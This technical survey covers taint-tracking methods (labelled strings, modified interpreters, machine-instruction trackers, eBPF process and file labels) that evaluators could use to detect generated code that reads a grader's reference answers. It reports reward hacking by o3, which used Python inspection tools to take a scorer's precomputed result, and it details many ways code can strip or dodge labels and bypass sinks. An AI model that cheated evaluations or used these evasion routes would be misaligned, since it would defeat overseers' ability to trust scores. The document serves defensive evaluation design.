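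When a library can't handle an operation, it can fail silently or stop the program. `ostr` raises an exception for several methods, including `format` and `encode`, which converts text to bytes. An f-string that contains an `ostr` also stops the program. This is useful in software testing, because the programmer can fix the line, but in an evaluation it could turn a correct solution into a failed one. The `tstr` wrapper for `encode` keeps the label but turns the bytes back into text, so encoding `hello` incorrectly produces the text `b'hello'`, with the `b` and quotation marks as part of the string.

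The Fuzzing Book recommends treating an unlabelled string as a possible secret. A programmer can follow this advice by labelling every string that is harmless. But in generated code, every constant is unlabelled, including the `50000` in the four-line program. A sink that rejected unlabelled data would reject most honest submissions as well as the answers that had lost their labels.

### Labels within the program's reach

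Even if a library had no missing methods, the generated code could still change the labels, because it runs in the same process. In `tstr`, the public method `clear_taint()` removes the label. Conti and Russo's library keeps its tags in an ordinary attribute, so `key.taints.clear()` deletes them all. Hiding the attribute wouldn't help much, because Python can't make an attribute inaccessible to other code in the same process.

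The program can also bypass the sink. The testers' version of `write` has to keep a reference to the original function to call it, and Python's inspection tools can retrieve that reference. The model o3 used such tools to find the scorer's precomputed result.

Bello and Russo state that taint analysis is not meant for situations where the attacker controls the code. Conti and Russo also assume that the programmer is not malicious, and they argue that an honest programmer would rarely copy a secret through indirect flows because the code would be long and unnatural. That seems right for indirect flows, but it doesn't cover `int`, `split` or f-strings, which appear in ordinary programs. Generated code can therefore lose these labels without any intent to hide data.

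The method is more reliable for code that the testers write themselves, because they can avoid the operations that lose labels and have no reason to attack the tracker. For example, if the test script that printed "expected 48213, got 48210" builds that message by joining labelled strings, a check on standard output can catch the mistake before the message reaches any model.

Other uses rely on the same cooperation. Tawesoft's *Untrusted* is a Python module, no longer under development, that wraps outside input in special types so that a programmer can't use it by accident. The Fuzzing Book's *Mining Input Grammars* runs programs and observes how they process each part of an input to work out the input's format. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) proposes a labelled string for the software around an AI agent, with a check before the agent calls a tool. The software's developers, not the model,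 would write that code, but the proposal is still a design sketch that hasn't been tested experimentally.

For generated code, an alarm from such a library is worth investigating, but the absence of one is only weak evidence that no labelled data reached a sink. If the program reads `answer.txt`, strips the final line break and passes the string to `write`, the label survives and the check at the sink detects it. Converting the string with `int` first produces an ordinary number without the label, so the sink raises no alarm.

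## Interpreters modified to track labels

A library's labelled strings lose their labels whenever Python produces a result without calling their methods. Tracking labels in the interpreter works better, because the interpreter carries out every operation in a Python program. Testers can modify it to compute a label alongside each value, so that arithmetic no longer needs wrappers. They can also make it store the labels in memory that ordinary Python code can't reach. Existing trackers do only part of this, largely because of where they store the labels.

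### One addition, step by step

CPython translates a program into *bytecode*, a list of simple instructions, and executes them one at a time. An addition takes its operands from a stack of temporary values and puts the result back there. A tracking interpreter can keep a second stack of the same shape for the labels, plus a label entry for each variable. These make up its shadow state. If `key` holds 48213 with the label ANSWER, the statement `total = key + 7` runs like this:

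| Instruction | Value stack afterwards | Label stack afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| load `key` | 48213 | {ANSWER} |
| load the constant 7 | 48213, 7 | {ANSWER}, none |
| add | 48220 | {ANSWER} |
| store in `total` | empty | empty; the entry for `total` is now {ANSWER} |

At the `add` instruction, the interpreter fetches the two numbers and then their labels from the same positions on the label stack. It adds the numbers, takes the union of the labels, and pushes each result onto its own stack.

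*Dynamic Taint Tracking in Managed Runtimes* (Livshits, 2012) surveys trackers for languages such as Java and PHP. It formalizes this step with a more general form of the union rule, which also allows labels that aren't sets of sources.

Functions written in Python need no rules of their own, because the interpreter executes their bytecode instruction by instruction. A built-in function such as `int` is compiled C code, so the interpreter handles only its arguments and its result. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mystra*, call these two kinds of operation transparent and opaque. Their tracker, Shar, works with CPython and two JavaScript engines, and takes its rules for opaque operations from a separate file. The rule for JavaScript's JSON parser is two lines long:

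```
rule JsonParse(str):
    propagate str -> @ret
```

The rule copies the argument's label to the return value. A similar rule for `int` would keep ANSWER on `key` in the four-line program. Since `int` itself would stay unchanged, `isinstance(x, int)` would still work.

Some opaque operations call back into the program. JavaScript's `map`, for example, applies a function from the program to every element of an array. Shar's rule for `map` passes the elements' label to the function's parameter, collects the labels of the function's results, and puts them on the new array.

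### A taint flag inside each string

The simplest way to make an interpreter track labels is to add a field to its string objects. felixgr's *pytaint* documents a modified CPython that Marcin Fatyga wrote during an internship at Google. Every string has a taint flag, which is passed on by 23 string methods, slicing, repetition, concatenation with `+`, and `%` formatting. The methods include `join`, so `"".join([secret[0:3], secret[3:5]])` keeps the taint that both of The Fuzzing Book's string types lost.

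pytaint doesn't record where a tainted string came from. Instead, a string can acquire *merits*, each of which certifies it for one kind of use, and a sink raises an exception if a tainted string lacks the required merit. This is roughly the reverse of a label with forbidden sinks. Testers could give the access token a merit for its own service and give the reference answer none. Under the most permissive of pytaint's three propagation settings, a web address built from the token and ordinary text keeps the merit. Adding the reference answer removes it, and the network check stops the request. The exception names the missing merit, but it can't tell the testers which secret was in the address.

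The flag exists only on strings, so `int(read("answer.txt"))` returns an unlabelled number. The flag also doesn't pass through `re`, Python's module for pattern matching. If the file contained `answer=48213`, a program that extracted the digits with `re` would get an unlabelled string.

Numbers are harder to label because CPython keeps a single object for each small whole number, so a flag on the object for 7 would mark every 7 in the program. Strings have a milder version of this problem because CPython sometimes stores equal strings only once. felixgr considers excluding tainted strings from this sharing or giving them a false hash (the number Python uses to look them up). In a dissertation on trackers that rewrite source code, Christophe (2024) lists such optimized representations of unchangeable values among the main obstacles to tracking where data came from.

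Shar attaches labels to the places that hold values. Its shadow stack has an entry for each operand of a running operation, and a separate table has an entry for each property of an object. Shar can therefore label the 7 in one variable without labelling the 7 in another, even when both variables refer to the same object.

### Rewriting the program

Testers can also leave the interpreter alone and change the program before it runs. A rewriter might turn `gap = own - key` into something like this:

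```
gap = own - key
gap_label = own_label | key_label
```

Here `|` is Python's symbol for set union. The same method works on bytecode, which has fewer kinds of instruction than the source language has kinds of statement. Christophe also calls complex syntax an obstacle, because a source rewriter has to handle every construct that can move a value.

Zhang and colleagues compared their own tool, Shar, which modifies the JavaScript engine, with the tracking stage of NodeMedic-FINE, which rewrites source code. On 136 known vulnerabilities in JavaScript packages, Shar detected 132 and NodeMedic-FINE detected 87. Of the 46 that only Shar detected, NodeMedic-FINE lost the label before the sink in 28, and its rewriter could not process the package in the other 18. Those 18 failures point to a risk for generated code, which may use syntax newer than the rewriter supports.

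### Label nodes in a syntax tree

Some interpreters execute an *abstract syntax tree* instead of bytecode. In this tree, `a + b` is an operator node with a branch for each operand. A taint tracker can insert its own nodes into the tree. *Dynamic Taint Tracking in Abstract Syntax Tree Interpreters* (Bonetta, Humer and Jordan, 2022), an Oracle patent application, describes two kinds. A container object holds each tainted number. A check node between the operand and the operator takes the number out of its container and records that it was tainted. The operator then adds ordinary numbers, and a second node above it puts the result into a new container.

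Built-in functions work the same way. In the application's example, the square-root function receives a plain number, so it needs no changes, and its result goes back into a container. Objects that can hold an extra field get a hidden flag instead of a container.

To save time, the tracker can replace a check node with an empty one after a series of runs in which all its values were untainted, but it has to restore the check when a tainted value arrives. Restoring it matters more than usual in a sandbox, because a program might run a loop thousands of times on its own data before reading `answer.txt`.

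One inventor on the patent application, which is not itself evidence that the design works, also worked on a system that researchers have built and measured. *Dynamic Taint Analysis with Label-Defined Semantics* (Kreindl, Bonetta and colleagues, 2022) extends TruffleTaint, a tracker for GraalVM, Oracle's virtual machine for several programming languages. TruffleTaint carries labels from one language to another within the same program. In the 2022 version, a label is an object with two methods. The tracker calls `receive` when a labelled value enters an operation, and `merge` when the operation has several labelled inputs. Testers could write an ANSWER label whose `receive` method raises an alarm if the operation writes to the submission file. If `receive` returns nothing, the label disappears, so testers could also use it to declassify a score.

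Rules from existing trackers need checking before testers use them for secrets. Shar removes the label from the result of JavaScript's `startsWith`, which reports whether a text begins with given characters, and Oracle's application suggests the same policy. That makes sense for hostile input, since an attacker can't smuggle a command through a yes or no. But a yes or no can reveal a secret. If a Python tracker copied this rule, the expression

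```
[answer.startswith(d) for d in "0123456789"].index(True)
```

would return 4, the first digit of the reference answer, without a label. Changing the rule fixes this case, provided that the tracker can label Booleans. The Oracle design can, because it puts them in containers like numbers.

### Successive designs for Java

Java trackers have a longer record than Python ones. Haldar described an early system that tagged user input in web applications and worked on compiled Java classes, so it did not need the source code. Bell and Kaiser report in *Dynamic Taint Tracking for Java with Phosphor (Demo)* that later general-purpose trackers required a specialized research version of the Java virtual machine (the program that executes Java bytecode), while those that ran on standard machines were limited, for example to strings.

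Phosphor rewrites bytecode to label all variables. According to *Phosphor Illuminating Dynamic Data Flow in Commodity JVMs* (2014), its developers wanted a tracker that people could adopt without recompiling the language's interpreter or having the application's source. Cox writes in *Improved Partial Instrumentation for Dynamic Taint Analysis in the JVM* that Phosphor also rewrites Java's core libraries. This works well for Java because much of its standard library is Java bytecode. A Python bytecode rewriter can't process `str.join`, which is written in C.

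A later version of Phosphor added optional tracking of indirect flows, let developers choose how labels merge, and lifted a limit of 32 labels. That limit would matter in a sandbox that gives every later commit in a project's history its own label. Cox worked on speeding up Phosphor by rewriting only part of a program. He describes an earlier analysis for selecting which parts to rewrite as effective but flawed. An error in that selection could cause labels to be lost.

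By 2025 the remaining problem was that tracking could change the program's behavior. *Dynamic Taint Tracking for Modern Java Virtual Machines* (Hough and Bell, 2025) compares two approaches. "Shadowing" stores labels beside the program's own data, for example in extra variables. It is precise but tends to disrupt the program. For example, when a Java program lists the fields of its own objects, the list may include fields added for tracking. "Mirroring" keeps labels in a separate structure, which disturbs the program less but often assigns labels incorrectly. Newer Java features made both the disruption and the labeling errors worse.

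Their tracker, Galette, combines the two. On 3,451 synthetic programs, it assigned every label correctly and preserved the programs' behavior on all four Java versions that had long-term support at the time. The result is strong for the constructs in those programs, but synthetic tests can't cover constructs that nobody thought to include. In an evaluation, preserving behavior is as important as labelling correctly, because a tracker that breaks a correct solution changes its score.

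### Code that appears during the run

Generated code can produce more code while it runs, look up its own variables by name, and read its caller's variables. Published evaluations of these trackers mostly use known vulnerabilities and synthetic programs, so the following table is inferred from the trackers' designs rather than measured.

| What the generated code does | Flag on strings (pytaint) | Labels in the interpreter's memory (Shar) | Rewritten program |
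|---|---|---|---|
| Runs unlabelled text with `eval` | label survives | label survives | survives if the tracker rewrites the text first |
| Runs labelled text with `eval` | lost | lost without a special rule | lost without a special rule |
| Imports a module during the run | label survives, but a sink may lack its check | label survives | survives if the tracker rewrites the module first |
| Reads variables through `locals()` or the call stack | label survives | lost without a special rule | lost without a special rule |

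`eval` runs a string as Python code. CPython compiles the string in `eval("own - key")` to bytecode and runs it like any other bytecode, so a modified interpreter applies its usual label-tracking rules. A rewriter has to intercept the call and rewrite the string before it runs.

The second row is harder to handle. In `key = eval(read("answer.txt"))`, the text is the labelled string "48213". CPython compiles it to bytecode that returns a single constant, and constants start without labels, so `key` is an unlabelled 48213. Copying the text's label to the result of `eval` fixes this line but not `exec("key = " + read("answer.txt"))`, because `exec` returns nothing and the code it runs assigns the number to `key`. To catch that, the tracker would have to give every constant in the new bytecode the labels of the text it came from.

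Imports cause fewer problems for a modified interpreter than for a rewriter, because the interpreter executes an imported module's bytecode in the same way as the main program's. A rewriter needs to process each module as it loads. Java provides a standard mechanism for this, and Python's import system also allows it.

pytaint has a different weakness here. Its labels are part of the interpreter, but it installs its sinks by replacing ordinary Python functions, and felixgr says to do this only after all imports have finished. Generated code can import whenever it likes. If the testers have replaced `os.system`, which runs a shell command, a program on Linux can import `posix` and call the original function as `posix.system`. The string is still tainted, but nothing checks it.

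*Reflection* means that a program inspects or changes its own parts while running. Inside a function, `locals()["key"]` returns the value of the variable `key` from a dictionary that CPython builds in C. If the label is a flag on the object, it survives because the dictionary contains the same object. If the label is attached to the variable's place in the shadow state, the dictionary entry is a new place with no label, so the tracker needs a rule to copy the label there. Attaching labels to places solves the problem of the shared 7 but makes reflection harder to track.

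The call stack poses the same difficulty. When o3 took the precomputed result from the scorer's variables, a label on that result would have survived only if the tracker had a rule for reading another function's variables. A rewriter that wraps functions in its own functions also changes the call stack, so a program that looks one step up finds the wrapper instead of its real caller. The program may then fail for reasons unrelated to cheating, or read the tracker's variables.

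### Keeping the program away from its labels

Livshits proves that his rules track taint correctly, assuming a program can't change or forge labels except through the functions listed for that purpose. A hostile program can violate this assumption in pytaint. Its strings have a method `_cleanfor`, which returns a copy with any merit the caller names, and a method `_propagate`, which returns a copy with the taint status of another string. Generated code could therefore call `secret._propagate("")` to get an untainted copy of the reference answer.

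Even a method that only reads labels can help a cheating program. pytaint's `istainted()` reports whether a string is tainted, and Oracle's application describes a similar function for JavaScript. A program could try different conversions of the answer until the function returned false, then submit that version. felixgr recommends that programmers use a configuration file instead of these methods. For generated code, testers would have to remove the methods from the interpreter.

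A rewritten program stores its labels in ordinary variables, so it can clear a label by assigning an empty set to `key_label` if it can work out the name. Rewriters can generate unpredictable names and hide them from reflection, but they have to filter the output of every function that lists variables, fields or stack frames.

Shar has the strongest separation of the three. Its version for V8, the JavaScript engine in Chrome, stores the table of object labels and the record of where each label came from outside the memory that V8 manages for the program, and JavaScript code has no reference to either. The same arrangement in CPython would keep ordinary Python code from reaching the labels, but the standard library's `ctypes` module and compiled extension modules can read and write memory at any address in the process. The labels are therefore safe from generated code only while it stays within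 Python's normal operations. Testers who want more protection have to remove `ctypes` and control which compiled modules the sandbox contains.

### The 2013 dispute and the cost of upkeep

When pytaint's developers invited discussion on Python's mailing list for new ideas, participants argued over who should maintain a taint mode. In the message *pytaint*, Reedy (2013) doubted that taint tracking belonged in Python's standard library, since web frameworks weren't part of it either. Andrew Barnert countered that the standard library already contained some of the functions that needed checks, such as `eval` and the one that runs database queries. He added that taint tracking required support from the language itself, so Reedy's suggestion would leave pytaint as a permanent *fork*, a separately maintained copy of CPython.

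Reedy replied that an outside package could replace `eval` with a version that checked its argument first. That would supply a sink, but it wouldn't carry labels through string operations. If supporting pytaint meant changing the string type, he wanted experience with a version for Python 3.3 or later before any serious discussion, because 3.3 had changed how strings were represented internally. Barnert also pointed out that nobody had investigated the burden on other Python interpreters. Reedy agreed, and presumed that two of them, Jython and IronPython, used the strings of Java and C#, to which a Python project can't add a field.

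pytaint modifies Python 2's `str` and `unicode` types, which Python 3 replaced with a different design. A model that writes current Python uses f-strings and other syntax that Python 2 rejects, so testers would have to port pytaint to Python 3 before they could run the model's code on it.

Livshits observed a year earlier that trackers of this kind had hardly spread beyond universities. He blamed both their slow execution and the difficulty of deploying them. He knew of one recent commercial deployment, which instrumented libraries rather than the interpreter.

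Shar's design makes porting easier. The versions for CPython and both JavaScript engines share a core of 3,941 lines of C++. The CPython version adds 1,092 lines, including 528 in the part of CPython that executes bytecode. A language model wrote the Python rules, which passed 222 tests. The tracker fully detected three of four real vulnerabilities in Python applications. It detected the fourth only partially, because the label was lost when the program wrote to a file.

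These figures cover the initial move to a new interpreter but exclude the work of keeping up with its releases. CPython's developers change its bytecode between versions and don't promise compatibility. Since version 3.11, CPython has also replaced frequently executed instructions with specialized ones, so an addition that runs repeatedly on whole numbers switches to a faster instruction. A tracker that modifies only the general instruction would lose the label after the first few additions. Testers have to check for this after every upgrade, for instance by running a loop that adds 7 to a labelled number a thousand times and inspecting the label at the end.

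## Native extensions and tracking at machine-instruction level

A modified interpreter tracks only the operations it executes itself, but Python programs do much of their heavy computation in *native extensions*, which are libraries of compiled code. For example, NumPy, the most widely used library for numerical arrays, sums an array by passing the address of a block of memory to a compiled loop, which runs without the interpreter.

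Suppose `key` holds 48213 with the label ANSWER, and the generated code continues like this:

```
parts = [key // 1000 * 1000, key % 1000]
arr = numpy.array(parts)
total = arr.sum()
write("submission.txt", int(total))
```

| Line | What happens | Labels in the interpreter |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The interpreter computes 48000 and 213 | {ANSWER} on both list elements |
| 2 | NumPy copies the numbers into a block of memory, eight bytes each, and returns a new array object | none |
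| 3 | A compiled loop adds up the block, and NumPy returns 48213 in another new object | none |
| 4 | `int` makes a Python integer, and its rule copies the label of its argument | none; the sink raises no alarm |

### Summaries of native functions

One remedy is to summarize how a native function affects labels instead of tracking them through its code, as Zhang and colleagues did for built-in functions. LLVM's *DataFlowSanitizer*, which adds label tracking to C and C++ programs at compile time, uses such summaries for functions it can't process. With `discard`, the return value has no label. With `functional`, it gets the union of the arguments' labels. With `custom`, the tracker calls a hand-written wrapper that receives the arguments and their labels and sets the labels of the result. The documentation uses `functional` for `tolower`, which converts a character to lowercase, but `custom`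 for `memcpy`, which copies a block of memory and so has to copy the block's labels too.

A `functional` rule for every NumPy function would fix the example if each rule looked inside containers. The list `parts` has no label of its own, so the rule for `numpy.array` has to collect the labels of the list's elements and put them on the array.

The same rule over-taints if each array has only one label. A program might append the two labelled numbers to a thousand measurements of its own, then sum only the measurements. The total would still carry ANSWER. So would the result of `numpy.zeros_like(arr)`, an array of zeros the same length as `arr`.

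The rule also misses results that a function doesn't return. `numpy.add(a, b, out=c)` writes the sums into the existing array `c`, so its summary has to include `c`. Arrays can also share memory. If a program creates a view of `arr` and then writes `key` into `arr`, the view contains the answer too, but it still has the label the tracker gave it before the write.

Libraries that store data between calls are harder to summarize. Python's `sqlite3` module can keep a database inside the process, and a program can insert the reference answer in one call and fetch it in another whose arguments are all constants. A summary could label the database connection, but everything the program later fetched through it would then carry ANSWER. `numpy.random.seed(key)` has no connection to label, because it changes a random number generator that the whole program shares. The next random numbers depend on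 the answer, and anyone who sees enough of them can find `key` by trying all 100,000 possible seeds from 0 to 99999.

*Neutaint* (2019), which proposes learning data flows with a neural network, lists complex library calls among the places where most trackers lose labels, because the return value may depend on the input only through decisions inside the library. DataFlowSanitizer has a setting for some of these cases, but by default it leaves the result of a string comparison unlabelled, so testers who want to track secrets have to change the setting. LLVM can also warn about calls to functions without a summary, but this warning is off by default.

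Testers could avoid writing summaries by treating a library as a taint source. *Extracting Clean Performance Models from Tainted Programs* (2020) does this for one value, manually giving the output of a third-party library its own label. In a sandbox, labelling every value that NumPy returns as UNKNOWN would catch the answer whose label was lost, but it would also flag nearly every honest numerical submission.

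### One label for every byte

The other remedy is to track taint at the level of machine instructions. The interpreter and NumPy both run as machine instructions that move and combine bytes, so the tracker can follow data from one to the other without a summary.

Kemerlis, Portokalidis and colleagues (2012) describe *libdft*, a tracker of this kind for 32-bit Linux programs. It keeps a label for each byte of the program's memory, in what they call shadow memory, and for each byte of the processor's general-purpose registers, which hold values during a computation. They chose bytes as a compromise. With one label per memory page (4,096 bytes), copying one labelled byte into a page would label the whole page, while one label per bit would take eight times the space and complicate the rule for addition.

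In the simplest version of libdft, each byte of data has one bit in shadow memory that records whether it is labelled. To find the bit for the byte at address 1003, the tracker divides the address by eight, which gives 125 with remainder 3, and reads bit 3 of byte 125 in the shadow memory. Another version uses a byte of shadow memory for each byte of data, which allows eight labels. If ANSWER is 1 and TOKEN is 2, a value with both labels is marked 3, and the processor can compute the union with a single bitwise OR.

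On a 64-bit machine, NumPy's sum might then run as follows, if both numbers in the block are labelled:

| Instruction | Data | Labels |
|---|---|---|
| Load eight bytes into a register | 48000 | copy the labels of the eight bytes |
| Add the next eight bytes | 48213 | take the union with their labels |
| Store the register in the result object | 48213 | copy the register's labels to the object |

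The rules must cover every kind of instruction that can move or change data. Kemerlis and colleagues wrote 92 routines, 45 of them for instructions that don't fit the general patterns. *Cipherfix* (2022), which uses the 64-bit successor libdft64, also describes its rules as handwritten. Another tracker, BAP-PinTraces, avoids much of this work. It takes each instruction's inputs and outputs from a general description of the instruction (*The Taint Rabbit*, 2020).

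Even libdft's rule for addition is approximate, because it combines labels byte by byte. Suppose a program adds a labelled 200, stored in one byte, to an unlabelled 100. The sum, 300, needs two bytes, and the second byte contains only the carry, which gets no label. A check on the whole number would still find the label on the first byte.

The original libdft ignores floating-point and vector registers, which is a more serious gap for numerical code. When an instruction stores a result from one of these registers in memory, libdft removes any label at the destination. Changing the second line of the example to `numpy.array(parts, dtype=float)` would therefore lose ANSWER. Whole numbers can lose their labels too, because compilers often use vector registers to add several numbers at once or to copy large blocks of memory. stevens-s3lab's *libdft*, a 64-bit version, supports basic instructions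 from the SSE and AVX vector families. NumPy's vector instructions depend on the processor, so a program that keeps its labels on one machine could lose them on a newer one.

### Tracking added at run time or at compile time

libdft adds its routines while the program runs. It uses Pin, an Intel tool that translates each stretch of machine code just before its first execution and can insert extra instructions. The testers don't need the source code of the interpreter or its libraries. This approach also covers machine code that appears during the run, for example when generated code writes a C program, compiles it and loads the result into its own process.

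The compiler inserts DataFlowSanitizer's tracking code, so the program usually runs faster than it would if the code were inserted at run time. The testers have to rebuild CPython, NumPy and the libraries they use, and write summaries for whatever they can't rebuild. Numerical libraries often contain hand-written assembly for operations such as matrix multiplication, and LLVM's documentation lists assembly as an example of code that needs a summary. DataFlowSanitizer also doesn't track C code that the model's program compiles, unless the program happens to use the right compiler settings.

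The tools also differ in how they label registers. libdft keeps a separate label for each byte of a general-purpose register. According to LLVM, DataFlowSanitizer keeps one label for the whole value. Loading eight bytes combines their labels, and storing the value puts the combined label on all eight. If only the digits in `key=4821` are labelled ANSWER and a compiled loop copies the text in one eight-byte step, DataFlowSanitizer labels the copied `key=` ANSWER too.

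Neither tool labels the answer file automatically. When a system call (a request to the operating system's kernel) writes data into the program's memory, libdft by default clears the labels on that data. The testers therefore have to attach their own function to the `read` call to label bytes from `answer.txt`. They need another for `mmap`, because a program can use it to make a file appear in its memory and then read the file with ordinary load instructions.

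A program that can write to any address in its process, for example through `ctypes`, may try to erase its labels. DataFlowSanitizer finds a label's address by XORing the data's address with 0x500000000000, so a program can do the same calculation and write a zero to that address. libdft guards against this by treating its own memory as unallocated. It checks the shadow memory on every access the program makes, so an attempt to overwrite a label causes a memory error.

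Kemerlis and colleagues mostly measured libdft's speed. To test detection, they built an attack detector on top of it and ran four known exploits against server programs. The detector stopped all four. Those tests tracked network data that was about to take control of a program, so they give little evidence about whether a label would survive processing by a numerical library.

### Labels on addresses

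Tracking taint through every machine instruction doesn't solve the table-lookup problem that Schwartz and colleagues described, in which tainted data selects an untainted entry. The problem occurs in CPython on the first line of the four-line program. To convert the text "48213" into a number, `int` uses each character as an index into a table of digit values. The character "4" comes from the answer file and is labeled ANSWER, but the 4 in the table is an unlabeled constant that has been there since the interpreter started.

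libdft's rule for loading data copies the label of the memory being read and ignores any label on the address. Under that rule, `key` has no label, and neither does anything the program computes from it. DataFlowSanitizer's defaults give the opposite result. Adding a labelled index to an address labels the address, and a value loaded from a labelled address takes that label as well as its own. `key` then carries ANSWER.

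This default also handles CPython's shared objects for small integers. When the program computes `key % 1000`, CPython uses the result, 213, to find the existing object for that number. The label goes on the object's address, so other uses of 213 stay unlabelled.

But the label then spreads to data that has little to do with the answer. Each Python object contains the address of a description of its type. If the interpreter reads that address through the labelled address of 213, the description's address is also labelled ANSWER, and so is whatever the interpreter reads from the description. A table entry can start a long chain of this kind if it holds another address, but not if it holds only a digit.

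Slowinska and Bos criticized such rules, known as *pointer tainting*, because the rules themselves can cause false alarms. They concluded that the technique was unsuitable for automatically detecting keyloggers and other malware that steals private data. *Tainting is not pointless* (2010) defends it mainly for protecting programs against memory-corruption attacks, and argues that many of the objections apply only to malware analysis. This defense offers little support for using pointer tainting in an evaluation sandbox, because tracking generated code is closer to malware analysis.

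Switching the rule off isn't a good solution either, because the tracker would then miss the reference answer after a plain call to `int`. A narrower policy would label values read from known conversion tables, such as the one for digits, and ignore labels on most other addresses. Users of libdft could try this, since it lets them replace the rule for particular instructions, but they would have to identify the tables in each version of the interpreter and its libraries.

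Writing to a labelled position raises a similar question. After `seen[key] = 1`, the position of the 1 reveals the value of `key`. By default, DataFlowSanitizer gives the stored value only its own label, and a constant has none. Adding the address's label would mark the 1 but not the zeros around it, even though the 1 and the zeros together show which position the program chose.

### Graphics-processor memory

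A graphics processor executes its own instructions, usually on data in its own memory. A Python program copies an array there, starts a routine on the graphics processor, and later copies the result back. libdft and DataFlowSanitizer track x86 instructions on the main processor, so they can follow the commands that start the routine but not the computation itself. Tracking a whole emulated machine has the same limit. DECAF, one of the trackers compared in *The Taint Rabbit*, is based on the emulator QEMU and adds its rules to the instructions QEMU translates, which don't include those running on a physical graphics card.

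This gap matters most when the task is to write a fast GPU routine, as in the o3 case that METR described. The scorer may keep its precomputed result in GPU memory, with a small Python object in main memory recording its location. If the generated code returns that same object, a label on it can survive. If the code first copies the result elsewhere in GPU memory, the copy gets a new object and a new address, and no CPU instruction has read or written the numbers.

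The tracker then has to fall back on summaries. A summary for the copy function can pass on the label, but a routine the model wrote has no summary. The testers could assume that every array given to the routine influences every array it can write to. That would over-taint results that used only part of the input. It could also miss a leak, because the routine may be able to read graphics memory outside the arrays it was given, including the scorer's result if that belongs to the same process.

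Labels can also be wrong when data comes back from a device. Linux programs control devices mostly through the system call `ioctl`, whose command numbers are often arbitrary. A tracker may be unable to determine which memory a command will overwrite, and so may leave old labels on new data. Kemerlis and colleagues considered this a minor limitation because ordinary applications don't use `ioctl`, but programs that use a graphics processor depend on it. Many devices can also write directly to main memory without any instruction on the main processor for the tracker to observe. Memory that was unlabelled before such a transfer stays unlabelled, even if it now holds the reference result.

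For these tasks, the testers can avoid the problem by having the scorer save the routine's output outside the process and compute the reference result only after that process has ended. Graphics memory then contains no reference result for the routine to find while it runs.

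## Labels on processes and files in the operating system

Whether a program is written in Python, C or assembly, it has to make a system call to the kernel to open a file, start another program or connect to the network. A tracker that monitors these calls can label whole processes and files and ignore the calculations inside a process. Once a process has read `answer.txt`, the tracker treats everything the process writes afterwards as possibly containing the answer.

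This avoids most of the failures described so far. The four-line program can convert the answer with `int`, pass it through NumPy or copy it around a graphics card, and its submission will still carry the ANSWER label, because the label belongs to the process. But the label is less precise, so a program that opens every file in its directory to count the lines, and then solves the problem properly, gets the same label as the four-line program.

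Testers can use *eBPF* to add such a tracker without changing the kernel's code or the generated code. eBPF is a Linux facility that runs small programs inside the kernel when chosen events occur, such as the end of a `read` call. Before loading one of these programs, the kernel checks that it will finish and access only valid memory.

The tracker can also pass each event to an ordinary program that builds a *provenance graph*, a record of which processes read and wrote which files, in causal order. After an alarm, testers can follow the graph back from the submission to the source. According to *Runtime Analysis of Whole-System Provenance* (2018), the graph needs a new node for each version of a process or file. Otherwise, a process that reads a file and then writes to it would create a loop in which each depends on the other. A single missing event can break the path back to the source,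 and a false event can add a process that wasn't involved.

### Four rules for passing on a label

Cui, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Warden*, describe an eBPF tracker for AI agents that has four rules:

| Event | Effect on the label |
|---|---|
| Fork: a process starts a child | The child gets the parent's label |
| Write: a process writes to a file | The file gets the process's label |
| Read: a process reads from a file | The process gets the file's label |
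| Exit: a child process ends | The parent gets the child's label |

A process keeps its label when it switches to a different program. A file's label belongs to its *inode*, the kernel's record of the file, so renaming the file doesn't remove the label. The tracker applies the read and write rules only after the kernel reports that at least one byte has been transferred, so a process that tries to read `answer.txt` without permission gets no label from the attempt.

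Agent-Warden has only one label, so a row of bits τ can describe the whole system, with a 1 for each process or file that carries the label. Each event has a matrix C, which contains a single 1, in the row of the giver and the column of the receiver. In a read, the file is the giver and the process is the receiver. The update rule is

τ(t+1) = τ(t) ∨ (τ(t) ⊗ C(t))

where ⊗ is matrix multiplication with "and" in place of times and "or" in place of plus, and ∨ combines two rows with "or", position by position. Since C contains a single 1, an event can change only the receiver's bit. For a giver x and a receiver y, the equation reduces to

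new τ(y) = τ(y) or τ(x)

This is the union rule for a single label, applied to processes and files instead of values. A 1 never turns back into a 0. The tracker makes this small update directly, without building the matrix.

The tracker can store the taint bits in two ways. It can keep them in a table indexed by process number, which works on older kernels. But Linux reuses process numbers, so the tracker has to delete old entries before an unrelated process inherits them. It can instead attach each bit to the kernel's record of the process or file, and the kernel then deletes both together.

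To test the rules, Cui and colleagues gave an agent a prepared task. The agent started a script that wrote a temporary file, and `mv` renamed the file. A monitoring script outside the agent then started `cat`, which read the renamed file. The researchers inspected the graph by hand after each run. Both storage methods produced the complete chain in all 30 runs on an x86-64 machine and all 30 on an ARM machine. Langfuse, a tool that logs what an agent's own software reports, did not connect the later read to the agent.

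These 120 runs show that the rules work reliably on one chain of events. The researchers checked only for labels that were supposed to appear, so the runs don't measure how often the tracker labels something it shouldn't.

### Starting from the agent or from the secret

Agent-Warden starts with a 1 on the agent's main process because it is meant to identify which activity on a machine came from the agent. In an evaluation, the testers already know that the submission came from the agent, so they need to put the 1 on `answer.txt` instead and start the agent at 0.

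The rules stay the same, but the results mean something different. Here is the four-line program under both arrangements:

| Event | Label starts on the agent | Label starts on `answer.txt` |
|---|---|---|
| Agent starts the program | program = 1 | program = 0 |
| Program reads `answer.txt` | program = 1 | program = 1 |
| Program writes `submission.txt` | submission = 1 | submission = 1 |

An honest program skips the middle step, but its submission still gets a 1 if the label started on the agent. The label distinguishes the two programs only if it started on the answer file, because the honest program's submission then gets a 0.

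Other existing systems start by labelling files. *P4CONTROL* (Bajaber, Ji and Gao, 2024) lets an administrator tag a sensitive file. Any process that reads the file inherits the tag, which then follows the data into other files and network packets, and a programmable network switch can drop the tagged traffic. *ContractWarden* (Cui, Gu and colleagues, 2026) has a person set each protected file to `allow`, `deny` or `no_egress`. Under `no_egress`, a process can read the file but then loses network access, as does any process it passes data to.

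Neither paper covers a grader's files, but `no_egress` is close to the network rule for ANSWER in the example policy. `no_egress` would not protect the submission file, because it permits local writes.

The order of events also matters when tracking starts from the secret. If the testers' software loads the reference answers and then starts the agent, the agent inherits the ANSWER label before it has done anything. The testers have to start the agent from a process that hasn't read the answers. They also have to finish setting up the tracker before any generated code runs. ContractWarden enforces this by holding the new process until it has installed the policy and checked the process's labels.

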